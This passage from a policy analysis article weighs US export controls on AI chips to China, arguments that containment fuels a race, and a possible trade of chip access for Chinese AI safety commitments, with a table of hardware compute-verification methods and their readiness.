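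An American company's closest competitor is usually another American company. A seven-month lead over China would not protect Anthropic from losing customers to OpenAI during a three-month pause. The national lead would give each company much time to slow down only if the US government made them all slow down together.

McGuire's observation that China still believes it can catch up weakens the bargaining argument, because a country that expects to catch up in a year or two may prefer to wait and negotiate then. The Los Angeles Times raised a different concern, that a Chinese government that admits it is losing might ask for a head start rather than accept equal limits. It pointed to earlier negotiations over trade and cybersecurity, in which Beijing presented itself as behind and obtained terms that Washington later regretted.

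### The case against containment

Critics argue that the controls make safety agreements harder to reach and AI development more hurried. Washington has said it wants as large a lead as possible and has cut off the chips China needs to catch up, so any American proposal to limit the most advanced models looks to Beijing like another way to hold China back, or a trap, as Jake Sullivan put it.

A limit on future models would affect the two countries differently. If both agreed not to train anything more capable than today's best American model, American developers would keep their present models and Chinese developers could at most catch up with them. Those terms might be fair if they reduced a danger to everyone, but a Chinese official who doubted the danger would think they committed China to second place.

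According to this argument, China will respond by building its own chips and developing AI faster. American officials will then cite Chinese progress as a reason for more controls and more speed. Each government can sincerely believe it is reacting to the other. The controls would also gradually weaken as China replaced American hardware, leaving Washington with a more suspicious rival and less influence over it.

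Chinese officials have criticised the controls in similar terms, though they avoid talking about a race. In New York, Xie called for cooperation to be the main theme of relations. Guo tied the AI dialogue to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", which can be read as an objection to talks on Washington's terms. China can also argue that American companies created the most serious dangers by competing to build AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

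The controls may not be driving a race in China. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that China saw several races and was more interested in spreading AI through manufacturing and other industries. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment noted that money also limits Chinese developers, the largest listed of which were then worth a small fraction of OpenAI. If he and Kennedy are right, Chinese developers would be cautious about the largest models even with unrestricted access to chips. American companies would also keep competing with each other whatever happened in China.

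The trap argument explains the lack of binding limits better than the lack of talks. Beijing accepted a dialogue and a warning channel in 2026, but neither would stop a Chinese company from training a model. According to Ansari, some researchers have proposed limits that would, including caps on computation enforced by the chips themselves. Neither government is known to have proposed such a limit to the other, so it is unclear whether Beijing would see it as a trap.

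### Trading chips for safety commitments

In principle, Washington could offer to relax some controls in return for limits on Chinese AI. It has refused to discuss this, most recently when Greer kept chips and equipment out of the New York talks. The idea still deserves attention because Beijing has few other reasons to accept a commitment that would put it at a disadvantage.

The two governments would want to check different things. Washington would need to know that exported chips stayed where they were supposed to be, that the military was not using them, and that Chinese developers kept to the limits when using Huawei's chips as well. Beijing would need to know that American developers followed the same limits, which would mean inspecting far more computing power than China has. It would also want assurance, which no inspection can provide, that Washington would not cut off supplies after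 the next election.

Some tools for monitoring or controlling AI hardware exist, but Ansari assessed 20 methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Who rents which chips, and for how long | Usable now | Misses companies that own their chips |
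| Software that classifies computing work | Whether a cluster is training AI | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Electricity and heat monitoring | Where large data centres are | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot tell AI from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation |
| Counters built into chips | How many operations each chip performs | Needs research and development | No working prototype secure enough for the purpose |

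The classifying software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in tests, but a forbidden run would be harder to identify if the developer tried to hide it. Electricity monitoring would also miss smaller runs. At about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, excluding cooling, the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 would draw about 2.6 megawatts, less than half a percent of Hong Kong's data centre capacity.

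Counters inside the chips could measure training directly. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but those counters are meant for finding faults, and software with access to the chip's controls could interfere with them. Secure versions would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, according to estimates Ansari cites. An agreement reached today therefore could not rely on them for about five and a half to eight years.

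By then Chinese companies may be using mostly Chinese chips. Washington could require Nvidia to add counters to the chips it exports, but Beijing would have to order Huawei to do the same. Ansari argues that this limits the time for building such checks into hardware while only a few companies make advanced chips. The checks would not have to be impossible to defeat, because chips could show when someone has tampered with them, like the seals nuclear inspectors rely on.

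A counter that reported to American officials, or stopped the chip at a set limit, would have the kind of functions that Chinese officials suspected were hidden in the H20. Both countries would need to inspect the counter's design and share control over it.

Rented computing power would be easier to trade for safety commitments than exported chips, because either government could end the deal without leaving hundreds of thousands of chips in China. The deal could also begin with existing records, since a data centre in Malaysia already tracks who uses its processors and for how long. Under the November rule, BIS decides case by case how much a Chinese company may rent above the limit. Washington could approve more rental for developers that agreed to independent safety tests before release, and withdraw approval from any that refused. Such a deal would cover only training outside China, and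 Chinese developers would have to let foreigners learn something about their work.

Singer and other opponents of a "chips for safety" deal would still object that Washington would give up computing power for promises it could not fully check. A deal could also give Beijing a reason to hold out for chips before agreeing to measures it would otherwise accept without them. It agreed to the warning channel without any relief from the controls, apparently because it wanted warnings too. A trade therefore makes more sense for limits that would burden China than for measures both governments already want.
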